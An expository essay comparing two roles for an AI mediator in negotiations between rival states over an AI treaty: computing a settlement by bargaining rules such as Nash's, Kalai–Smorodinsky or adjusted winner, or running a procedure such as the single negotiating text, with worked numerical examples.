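# Should an AI mediator between rival states compute a fair settlement or only run a fair procedure?

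## What a mediator can be neutral about

Two rival states negotiating a treaty on artificial intelligence (AI) can have a machine calculate a fair settlement or run a fair process. For the first, they tell the machine what they want and what each would be left with if the talks failed, and it calculates a settlement that meets a fairness condition they agreed on beforehand. For the second, the machine carries messages, keeps the draft and gives each side its turn, without favouring any particular result. People would probably call the machine neutral in either role, but in the first it is neutral in the terms it proposes, and in the second in how it treats the parties. A state could therefore reasonably trust a machine in one role and refuse it in the other.

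Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have proposed a treaty of this kind. A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and the more dangerous kinds of AI research. Verification is a key part of the plan because the parties do not trust one another. States that distrust each other this much will also distrust any mediator, and they will have a further reason to distrust an AI mediator because some company or government built it.

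### Mediators and arbitrators

A mediator helps others reach agreement but cannot impose one, whereas an arbitrator's decision binds them. The United Nations' 1992 handbook on settling disputes between states takes this distinction from the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907. Under those treaties, a mediator's proposals "have exclusively the character of advice and never have binding force", while states that go to arbitration undertake to submit in good faith to the award. Chile and Argentina tried both in their dispute over the Beagle Channel. After an arbitral award in 1977, they remained in dispute over its implementation, and in January 1979 they agreed to let Cardinal Antonio Samorè mediate.

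An AI that calculates the fairest settlement and proposes it to both states is still a mediator as long as either state can refuse. If both states agree in advance to carry out whatever it computes, it becomes an arbitrator, even though its code hasn't changed.

Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes both AI systems that run a procedure and ones that shape the settlement. One is a facilitator that interviews the members of a group and drafts statements they might all approve. Another hears each party's private information and searches for deals to propose. The third, an automated adjudicator, is the only one that would bind the parties, and its judgements could take effect directly through money held in escrow.

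### Facilitative and evaluative mediation

Mediators differ in how much they engage with the substance of a dispute. A facilitative mediator manages who speaks when and in what order the issues come up, and checks whether the parties have understood each other. An evaluative mediator also offers judgements or proposals, such as telling a party that its claim is weak or suggesting terms that both sides could sign.

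The labels come from a grid of mediator orientations that the law professor Leonard Riskin published in the 1990s, and lawyers have argued over them ever since. *Mapping Mediation* (1998), a reply to Riskin, argues that evaluation by a neutral should not be called mediation, though it accepts that mixed processes can be useful. Riskin redrew the grid in *Decisionmaking in Mediation* (2003). In *We Should Replace Mediation Models with a Unified Conceptual Framework* (2021), Lande complained that mediators and their teachers still treated the two labels as rival models, one good and one bad, and called the models very misleading. The labels may well be misleading as descriptions of mediators, but they work better as descriptions of acts. Suggesting an agenda is different from suggesting a treaty term, and whoever builds an AI mediator has to decide which to allow.

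The view that a mediator should only run the procedure has little support in practice between states. According to *International Dispute Settlement*, a mediator is "authorised, and indeed expected, to advance fresh proposals". The United Nations' *Guidance for Effective Mediation* (2012) is more guarded. It says that mediators usually have significant room to make procedural proposals, while their room for substantive ones varies and can change over time. That room changed in the 1962 talks on the transfer of West New Guinea. According to the United Nations handbook, the "moderator" began by trying to speed up secret, informal talks to draft an agenda, but came to think that those talks would have to produce the agreement itself. *Processes for Impasse Resolution* (Wagner, 1991), an inventory of methods for resolving conflicts, uses "process or content" as one of the two dimensions that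 apply to every method it lists. Whether a method addresses process or content is a useful question, but a mediator's answer may change during the talks.

Researchers have built some AI mediators that lean toward procedure and others that lean toward substance. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) describes an agent that helps with the process, tested on a conflict between roommates. It talks privately with each party before the negotiation, prepares them for it, and writes a report that a mediator can use later. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) reports an experiment that compared AI and human mediators in disputes between a buyer and a seller. On average, the AI mediators suggested a trade-off at 38% of their opportunities to send a message, compared with 7% for the human mediators, and suggesting a trade-off means getting involved in the substance.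 Instructions shape what a model writes, so the gap does not prove that language models are evaluative by nature, but a designer who wants a purely facilitative mediator should not assume that a model will be one by default.

Developers can also score AI mediators in ways that ignore whether a settlement is fair. *PROMEDIATE* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) placed AI mediators in simulated multi-party negotiations and measured how much agreement among the parties rose between the first ten turns and the last ten. In the hardest setting, a mediator designed for social intelligence raised agreement by 10.65%, against 7.01% for a generic one. Because this measures convergence regardless of the terms, a mediator that talked everybody into a lopsided deal could score as well as one that led them to an even deal.

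### Three kinds of procedural justice

The choice between computing a fair settlement and only running a fair procedure raises an older question about when a fair procedure leads to a fair result. Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, distinguished three cases.

Perfect procedural justice requires a standard for the right outcome that is independent of the procedure, and a procedure guaranteed to meet that standard. Rawls gives the example of dividing a cake when equal shares are fair. One person cuts the cake and takes the last piece, so the cutter will make the pieces equal to get the largest share possible. Rawls thought perfect procedural justice was rare, if not impossible, in cases of much practical interest.

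In imperfect procedural justice, there is a standard for the right outcome, but no procedure is sure to meet it. A criminal trial should convict the defendant if and only if they committed the offence. No rules of evidence guarantee that, and a court may convict an innocent person even when everyone does their job properly.

Pure procedural justice has no standard for a fair outcome apart from the procedure itself. If people freely make a series of fair bets and no one cheats, the resulting distribution of cash is fair, whatever it is. The entry *Procedural justice* (2015) in the *Cambridge Rawls Lexicon* explains that in gambling the procedure makes the outcome just, whereas in the cake and trial cases just outcomes make the procedure just.

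A mediator that calculates a target outcome, meaning a settlement picked out by a rule fixed in advance, belongs with the cake and the trial because the rule is an independent standard for the result. Given true information about what both states want, software could apply the rule without error, as in the cake case. But the information comes from the states, and Forethought concedes that, because of impossibility theorems, a party will sometimes gain by misrepresenting its position to the mediator. The trial is therefore usually the closer comparison, since the mediator can apply the agreed rule correctly to what the states told it and still propose the wrong settlement.

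A mediator that offers only procedural neutrality treats the parties alike in the steps of the process and favours no settlement. This approach relies on Rawls's gambling case, in which a distribution is fair because it results from fair bets. One of Rawls's conditions is that the procedure must actually take place. A distribution is not fair merely because fair bets could have produced it, since they could have produced almost any distribution. An AI that simulated the talks and announced their likely result therefore could not call that result fair on procedural grounds, because the talks never happened. It would have to defend the result on its merits, like any other target outcome.

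The other condition is that the gamblers must enter freely and under fair background conditions. Rawls was willing to leave the distribution of income and wealth to pure procedure only within just institutions, which rival states lack. If one state can walk away with little loss and the other cannot, even a scrupulously balanced exchange of drafts may reproduce that inequality in the treaty. This is a weakness of the procedural approach, but calculation does not obviously avoid it, because a rule that starts from what each state would get without a deal includes the same inequality.

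### Checking impartiality and accepting it

Under the United Nations guidance, mediators should ensure that the process is fair and balanced and also "seek to demonstrate" that it is. They need to demonstrate fairness because it is not always visible. Whether a rival can verify that the mediator was impartial is a separate question from whether the rival, and the people it answers to, will accept the result as impartial.

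Whether a state accepts a mediator does not depend only on whether it can check the mediator's reasoning. Chile and Argentina accepted a cardinal as mediator although they had no way of auditing his reasoning. Conversely, a state might recompute every figure in a proposed settlement, find no mistake, and still reject it because the rule seems to favour the other side. Forethought makes the similar point that even if automated adjudicators really are neutral, people will need to be highly confident in them before agreeing to be bound by them when the stakes are meaningful.

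Impartiality also does not require indifference to everything. The United Nations guidance distinguishes it from neutrality, because a mediator may have a mandate to uphold certain universal principles and may have to tell the parties so. An AI mediator that declined to help draft a treaty in breach of international law could still be even-handed between the two states. But they would want to know before they began that it would not be neutral about every treaty they might write.

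Practitioners are wary of letting AI act as the mediator. In *AI and the Future of Mediation*, Atalan, Jensen and Reynolds drew on a workshop of more than 45 mediators and technology experts, where the central worries about adopting AI were trust, confidentiality and misrepresentation. They concluded that AI's most credible role is to support work that human mediators control. Some of those consulted have a professional stake in that conclusion, but they also know better than most what parties to a conflict will tolerate.

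### Two states and two issues

The approaches can be compared in numbers with a small example. States A and B must settle how closely each may inspect the other's computing sites and how many advanced chips each may hold. On each issue, a treaty can adopt either state's preferred terms or anything in between. Getting its way on inspections is worth 70 points to A and 40 to B, while getting its way on chips is worth 30 to A and 60 to B. The example assumes that these preferences are known, honestly reported and linear, so a state that gets halfway to its preferred terms on an issue receives half the points.

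Let x be the share of the inspection issue that goes A's way and y the share of the chip issue that does, each between 0 and 1. The payoffs, meaning what the treaty is worth to each state, are then:

A's payoff = 70x + 30y

B's payoff = 40(1 − x) + 60(1 − y)

The feasible set contains every pair of payoffs that some treaty can produce. It forms a parallelogram when A's payoff is plotted on one axis and B's on the other. The corners correspond to the four treaties that give each issue wholly to one state. If the talks fail, both states get zero, so the disagreement point is (0, 0), which lies outside the parallelogram.

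| Result | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A's terms on both issues | 100 | 0 |
| A's terms on inspections, B's on chips | 70 | 60 |
| B's terms on both issues | 0 | 100 |
| B's terms on inspections, A's on chips | 30 | 40 |
| Each issue split in half | 50 | 50 |
| No treaty | 0 | 0 |

Splitting each issue down the middle wastes value, even though it looks fair. Suppose both sides start at 50 points, and B gives up its half of the inspection issue in return for A's half of the chip issue. A gains 35 points and loses 15, while B gains 30 and loses 20. Both end up better off, with A at 70 and B at 60.

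The same kind of swap benefits both sides under any treaty that gives A less than all of the inspection issue and B less than all of the chip issue. If B gives A a tenth of the inspection issue in return for a tenth of the chip issue, A gains 7 points and loses 3, while B gains 6 and loses 4. No such swap is possible once A has all of the inspection issue or B has all of the chip issue. Those treaties make up the efficient frontier, the set of settlements in which neither side can gain without the other losing.

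The frontier starts at (100, 0), where A has everything. A gives up the least for each point B gains by conceding on chips first. The whole issue is worth 30 points to A and 60 to B, so B gains two points for each point A loses. This gives a straight line from (100, 0) to (70, 60), along which B's payoff is 200 minus twice A's. After that, A has only inspections left to concede. They are worth 70 points to A and 40 to B, so B gains four-sevenths of a point for each point A loses. The line then continues less steeply to (0, 100), with B's payoff equal to 100 minus four-sevenths of A's.

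Anywhere on that bent line, one state can gain only at the other's expense. Choosing among the treaties on it takes some further principle, because the points record how each state ranks the issues for itself, not whether a point matters as much to A as to B. At (70, 60), B might also ask for a tenth of the inspection issue. A would lose seven points and B would gain four, moving the payoffs to (63, 64). Both treaties are efficient, so efficiency cannot settle whether A should agree. A rule of fairness could, if both states had accepted one beforehand; otherwise they would have to keep talking.

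## The case for computing the settlement

If two states adopt a rule of fairness before they know which treaty it selects, neither can easily complain later that the mediator chose the terms to suit the other. Nalebuff's *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining* describes one reading of bargaining theory in which the parties accept some general principles as fair, and those principles lead them to a single settlement. Mathematicians can also prove, before anyone uses a rule, that it never selects a treaty that both states could improve on, for instance. Nobody can guarantee this for a round of talks, which may well end with payoffs of (50, 50) when (70, 60) was available.

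Calculating the settlement also removes much of the advantage of negotiating skill. A delegation may be able to sit through another six months of talks, bluff well, or understand the technical annexes better, but none of this enters the formula. In *The Bargaining Problem*, the paper that founded this branch of theory, Nash (1950) assumed that the bargainers were "equal in bargaining skill". Real delegations differ in skill, but a mediator that works only from the states' preferences and the disagreement point can treat them as equally skilled, although power still affects the settlement through the disagreement point.

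### Nash's four axioms

Nash listed conditions that any reasonable settlement should meet and showed that only one rule meets them all. In Nalebuff's notation, S is the set of feasible payoff pairs, the disagreement point is (0, 0), and F(S) is the pair that the rule selects. S has to be closed, bounded and convex. Convexity means that any mixture of two feasible results is also feasible. The treaty between A and B on inspections and chips satisfies this requirement because the states can adopt any terms between their preferred ones.

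Efficiency requires that if F(S) = (x₁, x₂), then S contains no other pair (v₁, v₂) with v₁ ≥ x₁ and v₂ ≥ x₂. An impartial mediator should not waste value that both states could have, so it should not split both issues in half.

The settlement rule should also satisfy scale invariance. Because A's points and B's are not comparable, doubling all of one state's points should not change the treaty. An impartial mediator should not give a state more for describing everything as vital. Formally, F(λS) = λF(S) for any positive multipliers λ = (λ₁, λ₂), one for each party, where S is the set of point totals the two states could reach and F selects the settlement from it.

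The symmetry axiom requires that if S contains (x₂, x₁) whenever it contains (x₁, x₂), then F(S) = (x, x) for some x. When only their names distinguish the two states in the problem, they get the same utility. This axiom is the closest to what people ordinarily mean by impartiality, although Nash explained it as expressing equal bargaining skill.

Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that if S is part of a larger set S′, and F(S′) lies in S, then F(S) = F(S′). Removing treaties the mediator would not have proposed therefore does not change its proposal. Nash argued that if two rational people would settle on a point in S′ that also lies in S, they should be willing to agree not to try for anything outside S. The condition's appeal for a mediator is more practical, because neither state can change the proposal by getting the other's extreme demands struck off the list.

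### Why the axioms lead to a product

The only rule that satisfies all four axioms selects the feasible pair with the largest value of

(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂)

where u₁ and u₂ are the payoffs from a treaty and d₁ and d₂ are the payoffs without one.

For A and B, this is the treaty that gives A its terms on inspections and B its terms on chips. Along the frontier from (100, 0) to (0, 100), the product of their payoffs rises to 70 × 60 = 4,200 at the bend and then falls. Splitting each issue in half gives a product of only 2,500.

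These numbers can be used to illustrate Nash's proof. Dividing A's payoffs by 70 and B's by 60, which scale invariance permits, turns (70, 60) into (1, 1). No feasible pair now adds up to more than 2, because a small step from (1, 1) towards such a pair would give a product above 1, and 1 is the maximum. The feasible set therefore fits inside a large square that is symmetric between the two states and has one side on the line u₁ + u₂ = 2. If every pair in that square were feasible, symmetry would require equal payoffs and efficiency would require a point on the line, which leaves only (1, 1). Since (1, 1) also belongs to the smaller, actual feasible set, it must be the solution there too, by independence of irrelevant alternatives. Undoing the scaling gives (70, 60).

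The rule extends to more than two parties, which matters for a treaty that a whole coalition would join. According to *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), a condition called multilateral stability can replace independence of irrelevant alternatives. This condition requires that if some parties' payoffs stay fixed and the others renegotiate among themselves under the same rule, the others get the same payoffs as before.

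### The Kalai–Smorodinsky alternative

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proved that a different set of four axioms also leads to a single solution. They kept efficiency, scale invariance and symmetry, and replaced independence of irrelevant alternatives with monotonicity. Monotonicity says that if new possibilities let B do at least as well as before at every level of A's payoff, and the most A could get is unchanged, B should not end up worse off. The same holds with the parties exchanged.

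The Nash solution can fail this test. Suppose engineers find a way to inspect computing sites that exposes fewer secrets, which makes possible a treaty worth 95 to A and 55 to B. The new frontier runs straight from (0, 100) to (95, 55) and then straight down to (100, 0). For any given payoff to A, B can now get at least as much as before, yet the Nash solution moves from (70, 60) to (95, 55). B loses five points because inspections improved, so it would have had a reason to obstruct the research.

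The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could hope to gain. A and B could each hope for 100, so their payoffs are equal. They meet at 700/11, or about 63.6 each, on the stretch of the frontier where B's payoff is 100 minus four-sevenths of A's. Compared with the Nash solution, A gives up one-eleventh of the inspection issue. With the better inspections, both payoffs would rise to about 67.9.

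The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule has a weakness too. Suppose B persuades A to rule out all treaties worth more than 70 to A, plausibly arguing that B would never sign one. The Nash solution doesn't change. Under Kalai–Smorodinsky, however, the most A could get falls from 100 to 70 while B's maximum stays at 100, and the solution drops to 50 for A and 71.4 for B. A has lost more than 13 points by giving up treaties it was not going to get. Between rival states, this is probably the more serious of the two defects, because a state can argue for excluding treaties far more quickly than it can develop a new inspection method, which takes years.

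### Adjusted winner

Diplomats may find it easier to accept a method that they can carry out on paper. Steven Brams, a political scientist, and Alan Taylor, a mathematician, devised adjusted winner in the 1990s, and scholars have since tried it on the Camp David negotiations. It works as follows for A and B:

1. Each state spreads 100 points over the issues. A puts 70 on inspections and 30 on chips, and B puts 40 and 60.
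2. Each issue goes to the state that put more points on it. A wins inspections and has 70 points, and B wins chips and has 60.
3. The state that is ahead hands issues over, beginning with the one where its points exceed the other's by the smallest ratio. A is ahead and has only inspections to give.
4. If handing over a whole issue would go too far, the states split it so that their totals are equal. When A gives up a share t of inspections, 70(1 − t) = 60 + 40t, so t = 1/11.

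Both states finish with about 63.6 points, as they do under Kalai–Smorodinsky. The results match because each state's best possible result is worth 100 points and no treaty is worth zero. The settlement is efficient, and neither state would prefer the other's share to its own. The states have to split at most one issue, however many there are.

Under adjusted winner, stamina at the table no longer helps, but a state can still gain by spying on its rival's priorities. Suppose that A has good intelligence about B's priorities and reports 42 points for inspections and 58 for chips. A still wins inspections, but B now appears to be ahead, 60 points to 42, and has to hand over about 15% of the chip issue. By A's true preferences, the treaty is worth 74.6 points, 11 more than if A had reported honestly. B's payoff falls to about 50.8.

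### From points to treaty text

No delegation arrives with a function that assigns a number to every possible draft of a treaty. EarlyTerms' *Mediator AI* (2026) records that Ian Clarke, the founder of the Freenet software project, launched Mediator.ai on April 20, 2026 to get around this problem. In *Show HN*, posted on the forum Hacker News under the name sanity, Clarke wrote that he and his fiancée had hired a mediator eight years earlier to help with a prenuptial agreement. He found the meetings useful but felt they lacked a systematic way to reach a final text. Nash's solution seemed to offer one, but it needed utility functions, which even experts struggle to write for a complicated negotiation. Clarke's idea was that language models are poor at putting a number on a draft but good at judging which of two drafts someone would prefer.

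Mediator.ai therefore starts by having each party tell a language model privately what it wants. It then uses comparisons between drafts to estimate how much each draft is worth to each party, much as chess ratings are estimated from the results of games. A draft's score is the Nash product, which multiplies the parties' gains over having no deal, so a draft that leaves one party no better off scores zero however much the other gains. A genetic algorithm searches for better drafts by keeping those that score well, varying and recombining them, and scoring the results.

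All this depends on the comparisons. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) treats it as a strong assumption that such local judgements are enough to reveal how a person wants a decision rule to work. The launch example had a different problem. Two partners, Maya and Daniel, had started a bakery on equal terms. Maya now wanted a 70/30 division, Daniel wanted to keep 50/50, and the software proposed 60/40, with Daniel able to return to half by recommitting to the business. Several readers of sanity's post objected that this was just splitting the difference. The Nash product itself does not depend on opening demands. But a model that infers preferences from what people tell it may well treat a demand as a preference, and then a party could gain by asking for more.

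A party that hardly cares about an issue but can veto the deal does well under the Nash solution. For states, this is partly an advantage, because the stronger state would refuse a proposal that ignored the veto.

*Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar, 2026) presents a generative model that proposes payoffs for the parties rather than text, without being given the efficient frontier. Its proposals always left each party at least as well off as it would be with no deal. The model reached 99.45% of the efficiency of the exact Nash solution on artificial problems, but only 88.67% and 54.24% on two collections of human negotiations. Calculating the settlement is the easy part when the preferences are known exactly, and the lower scores are a better guide to what a mediator would face.

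*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) applies voting theory to written text. It aims to have a language model write a short list of statements that represents what a population thinks. The list must meet a standard called balanced justified representation. With n people and k statements, each statement is assigned to represent about n/k people. The list fails if a group of at least n/k people would all rate the same unlisted statement at or above a certain level and all rate their assigned statements below that level.

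To meet the standard, the model writes the statement that would get the highest rating from any group of n/k people, where a group's rating is that of its least satisfied member. It then sets those people aside and repeats the step for the rest. Fish and colleagues proved that this works if the model can correctly predict how a given person would rate a given statement and find the statement that would best satisfy a group of the required size. They then tested separately how close a real model comes to doing both. In a survey about personalizing chatbots, 93 of 100 participants felt mostly or perfectly represented by a list of five statements.

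This division of labour would suit a treaty mediator, since the proof covers the rule and experiments cover the model. But the standard is too weak for two states and one text. It excludes (50, 50), because both states would rate (70, 60) above 50, but it allows (100, 0), because no treaty could give A more. The writing procedure does better because, with two parties and one statement, it looks for the treaty whose lower rating is as high as possible, which gives each state 63.6. But this treats a point of A's as equal to a point of B's, which Nash's scale invariance was meant to avoid.

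### Too many fair rules

The main objection to computing a settlement is that the states will argue about the rule exactly as they would have argued about the treaty. Nash's axioms and Kalai and Smorodinsky's are both reasonable, but A would choose Nash's rule and B would choose Kalai and Smorodinsky's. Theorists also keep proposing new rules, such as the efficient compromise for two parties in Echenique and Núñez's *Compromise by "Multimatum"* (2026).

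Nalebuff's company and one 2,000 times its size could save $5 million by purchasing jointly, but they had to agree on how to divide the saving. The large company asked for 80%, arguing that money meant so little to it that it needed $4 million to benefit as much as the small company would from $1 million. Nalebuff's side replied that if money meant so little to the large company, it could easily give up 80%. The large company was equalizing gains, while Nalebuff's side was equalizing sacrifices. Nalebuff shows that Nash's axioms can produce different settlements depending on whether one measures up from having no deal or down from each party's ideal, so even agreeing on the axioms might not end the dispute.

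*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Riché and colleagues, 2021) reports the same problem among artificial agents. Researchers usually test cooperation between learning agents in games with one obviously cooperative outcome, but bargaining problems have several, which the players rank differently. Agents that were willing to cooperate but had different standards for a cooperative outcome often failed to cooperate at all. Agents that could switch between norms did considerably better. However, an agent that will accept any reasonable norm can expect to get the one its opponent likes best, while an agent that insists on its own risks a breakdown. A state choosing a rule for a mediator faces the same tradeoff.

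The stakes of the choice depend on the case. With the original figures, the disagreement is over one-eleventh of the inspection issue, worth 6.4 points to A and 3.6 to B, on a frontier that runs from (100, 0) to (0, 100). A calculation that narrows a dispute that far has resolved most of it. The stakes are different if A would be fairly comfortable without a treaty and gets 50 points when the talks fail.

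| Rule | If no treaty is worth 0 to A | If no treaty is worth 50 to A |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | A 70, B 60 | A 75, B 50 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | A 63.6, B 63.6 | A 79.2, B 41.7 |
| Adjusted winner | A 63.6, B 63.6 | A 63.6, B 63.6 |

The gap between the rules is now larger, and the two states' preferences have reversed, so A prefers Kalai–Smorodinsky and B prefers Nash. Adjusted winner gives the same result as before because it does not depend on the disagreement point, so a state with a good alternative has little reason to agree to it.

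The reversal is the best answer to the objection. States that do not yet know what their alternatives to a deal will be cannot tell which rule will favour them, so they can choose one on its merits. This works only if they choose early, because two rivals in the middle of a crisis know roughly what they would get without a deal, and each could work through the table above for itself. A rule has better prospects when states adopt it for a long series of disputes in which they will sometimes be A and sometimes B.

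### Peitler's argument against both rules

Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, argues that neither the Nash nor the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solution is fit for an arbitrator. Suppose two states equally want to host the headquarters of a treaty's inspectors, and it can't be in two places. Both solutions would have the arbitrator toss a coin. But an arbitrator who satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms of rational choice under uncertainty values a gamble at the probability-weighted average of the values of its outcomes. The value of the toss is therefore midway between the values of the two locations, so the arbitrator can never strictly prefer it to both.

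Peitler turns this into two axioms. Under "no benefit of randomization", a settlement that is among the best when lotteries are unavailable is still among the best when they are allowed. Under "convexity", if two settlements are both best and lotteries are allowed, then any lottery between them is best as well. Peitler adds efficiency, scale invariance, a weaker form of symmetry, and a weaker form of Nash's independence axiom that applies only when removing options leaves each party's best possible payoff unchanged. Together these six conditions single out the relative utilitarian solution, which maximizes

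u₁/m₁ + u₂/m₂

where payoffs count from the disagreement point and m₁ and m₂ are the most that each party could gain.

For two parties the proof resembles Nash's. It starts with a problem in which payoffs are rescaled so that each party's best is 1 and the only efficient results are (1, x) and (x, 1). Weak symmetry requires selecting both. Both remain selected when lotteries become available, and convexity then adds the whole line between them, where the payoffs sum to 1 + x. Any other problem, once rescaled, fits inside a region bounded by such a line and touches the line. The weaker independence axiom then requires selecting the points of contact, where the sum of payoffs is largest.

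The argument is weaker against a treaty like the one between A and B. As Peitler acknowledges, the axiom about randomization places no restriction on convex problems, the kind that Nash, and Kalai and Smorodinsky, had in mind. A and B can write intermediate terms into the treaty, and an arbitrator may prefer those terms without having any preference for gambling. The relative utilitarian solution for A and B is (70, 60), the same as Nash's. Nalebuff's weaker axioms also allow only the stretch of frontier between the relative utilitarian and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, so for A and B all these arguments concern the same eleventh of the inspection issue.

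Peitler has a point about indivisible issues, such as the headquarters, but rival states need not accept it. Peitler allows that a public coin toss can be rational if the parties care about how the decision is made, or if the toss breaks a tie. A coin toss also stops a biased arbitrator from rewarding a favourite, but Peitler sets this reason aside by assuming that the arbitrator is unbiased. Two states that suspect each other of having influenced the AI cannot assume that, and might prefer the coin for this reason.

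The relative utilitarian solution also fails to settle a simple dispute. If two parties who are indifferent to risk divide a dollar, every division of the whole dollar gives the same sum of utilities, so giving all of it to one party is as good as giving half to each. Peitler replies that fairness means equal consideration rather than equal results, and quotes the American Arbitration Association's statement that its arbitrators decide clearly for one party in over 94.5% of cases. But commercial arbitrators usually have a contract to interpret. A rule that permits any division would be of little use to states dividing something that neither has a prior right to.

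### Bargaining over the rule

If states disagree about rules, perhaps they can bargain over the rules too, which theorists call meta-bargaining. Van Damme (1986), in *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal*, designed a game for this. Each party names a rule and demands what that rule would give it. If the demands are incompatible, the parties discard every outcome that gives either of them more than it just demanded, apply their rules to the remaining outcomes, and demand again.

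Suppose A names Nash and B names Kalai–Smorodinsky. A demands 70 and B demands 63.6, but no treaty can provide both. They then discard every treaty that gives either side more than it demanded. The Nash solution is still (70, 60), so A repeats its demand. But B's best possible result has fallen from 100 to 63.6, while A's has fallen only to 70, so B's rule now gives it 61.4. B demands 60.6 and then 60.2 in the following rounds, and it ends up at 60, which is what A's rule gives it, even though B followed its own rule throughout.

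Van Damme considered the rules that are efficient, symmetric and scale-invariant and that respond in a particular way to a party's aversion to risk. Among these, only the Nash solution is an equilibrium in every bargaining problem. If both parties name it, neither can gain by naming another rule. *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution* (Trockel, 2002) reaches a similar result with a game that allows every rule and any number of players. A mediator could tell the states that they need not agree on what is fair, because self-interest would lead them both to the Nash solution.

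However, the result depends heavily on the game. Van Damme's game discards outcomes that no party demands, which doesn't affect the Nash solution because it satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives. According to *Mechanisms supporting the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* (2003), Chun altered van Damme's game so that only the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution was optimal. *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* presents another variant, in which the only equilibrium is the egalitarian solution, which gives the parties equal gains. Naeve-Steinweg (1999) also showed that van Damme's game can produce an inefficient outcome when the parties name different rules, and proposed a repair.

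*A meta-allocation mechanism in cooperative bargaining* (Anbarci and Yi, 1992) offers a gentler procedure that repeatedly improves the disagreement point. Each party is guaranteed the smaller of the two amounts that the competing rules would give it, and bargaining restarts from those amounts, which are 63.6 for A and 60 for B. Above that point the frontier is a straight line, and Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky both select its midpoint, so A finishes with about 66.8 and B with about 61.8. This seems a natural compromise, although A would do better under van Damme's game and B under Chun's.

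Studying how societies sustain their norms does not single out a rule either. Tatur (2024), in *On bargaining norms as solutions to cost–minimization problems*, asked which bargaining norms are easiest to uphold when people can break them at a cost. The answer was the Nash solution, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, an equal split of the money, or something else, depending on the assumptions about those costs. Two states that cannot agree on a rule would therefore have to agree on a procedure for choosing one, and each can calculate in advance which procedure it would prefer.

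## The case for running only a procedure

Two states that disagree about fairness can still agree on a treaty. Each only has to decide that the treaty is better than none, possibly for reasons the other would reject. A mediator that runs a procedure without proposing a fairness rule therefore lets them skip the argument over whether to use Nash's rule or Kalai and Smorodinsky's.

Luban (1985), in *Bargaining and Compromise*, sees the same difficulty in the popular advice that negotiators should appeal to objective criteria instead of trading offers. Negotiators are unlikely to propose a criterion under which they would gain little. Luban also cites experiments in which people overvalued their own case even when the experimenter told them to be impartial.

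### What the states keep

Mediators use the term "self-determination" for the parties' right to decide for themselves. The Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators, which three American professional bodies adopted in 2005, list it first and define it as "a voluntary, uncoerced decision in which each party makes free and informed choices" about process and outcome. Under the Standards, a mediator may not undermine it to get a higher settlement rate.

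A state that can refuse a computed settlement still formally decides for itself, but it looks unreasonable if it rejects terms that the AI mediator has labelled fair. Rejecting a draft that nobody has called fair does very little harm to its reputation. A government also has to defend the treaty at home, which is probably easier if it chose the terms itself than if a formula produced them.

A procedure also spares the states from ranking all their aims in advance. Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist, helped negotiate the charter of the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, a Cold War research centre, and became its first director. In *Contributions of Applied Systems Analysis to International Negotiation*, he imagined two countries with 100 issues to settle, covering economics, security, governance and sovereignty. Each country's negotiator takes instructions from a committee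 whose members guard different concerns. The committee typically issues an extreme position that suits all its members and says little about trade-offs, so the negotiator has to keep going back for guidance. Even a single official would struggle to state a complete and coherent set of trade-offs, and a divided committee would struggle much more. Raiffa thought that telling such a government to settle its internal differences before negotiating could be bad advice, because the internal fight might be too divisive.

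Working through drafts raises only the trade-offs that the text requires, so neither state has to write down a full ranking of its priorities that spies could steal. Such a ranking would help a rival, as in the adjusted winner example, where A gained 11 points by learning B's priorities.

The parties can also invent terms that nobody listed at the start. The founders of IIASA first called it "The Center for the Study of Problems Common to Advanced Industrialized Societies". They then began to question whether the problems were common and what an advanced society was, and for about a year they discussed a "No-Name" centre. Raiffa suggested "Applied Systems Analysis", which caught on because no one already had an idea of what it meant. A mediator that calculated a settlement from the options listed at the start could not have chosen that name.

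Raiffa called this technique "creative obfuscation", and it could backfire. The negotiators replaced "advanced societies" with "modern societies", which was equally unclear. When a specialist at the French foreign ministry checked the charter and asked what the phrase meant, the question held them up for another three months. Similar vagueness in an AI treaty about which sites count as computing sites could do far more harm.

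### The single negotiating text

The IIASA negotiators began with several rival packages, and the process was quite confusing. They agreed that the British scientist Sir Solly Zuckerman should combine the proposals into a single working charter that left many points open. The delegates nudged it towards their own preferences until all could accept it, and only the location needed a vote. They also agreed that no point was final until they had agreed on every point.

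This is the method known as the single negotiating text: one draft, held by the mediator, which the parties criticize and the mediator revises. Simmons, in *A History of Roger Fisher's Single Negotiating Text*, credits its creation to Fisher, a Harvard law professor, whereas Wagner attributes it to Louis Sohn, an international lawyer. President Carter used it at Camp David in 1978. Fisher and William Ury made it widely known in *Getting to Yes* (1981), where they explained it with an architect designing a house for a couple who want different houses. The steps are as follows:

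1. The mediator interviews each side about its interests. The architect does not ask the couple to settle whether there will be a bay window, but asks why one of them wants it.
2. The mediator writes a rough draft of the whole agreement and tells both sides that nobody has to accept it.
3. Each side says what is wrong with the draft.
4. The mediator revises the draft to deal with the criticism and asks for more. This step may happen many times.
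5. When the mediator can find no further improvement, it asks each side to say yes or no to the whole text.

Raiffa's *The Art and Science of Negotiation* (1982) treats the successive drafts as steps towards the efficient frontier. *The Impact of a Biased Starting Position in a Single Negotiation Text* (Korhonen, Oretskin and colleagues, 1995) describes Raiffa's version as starting from a proposal that is usually nowhere near the final agreement. Each new draft should improve both parties' positions, and the last should ideally leave no joint gains to be made.

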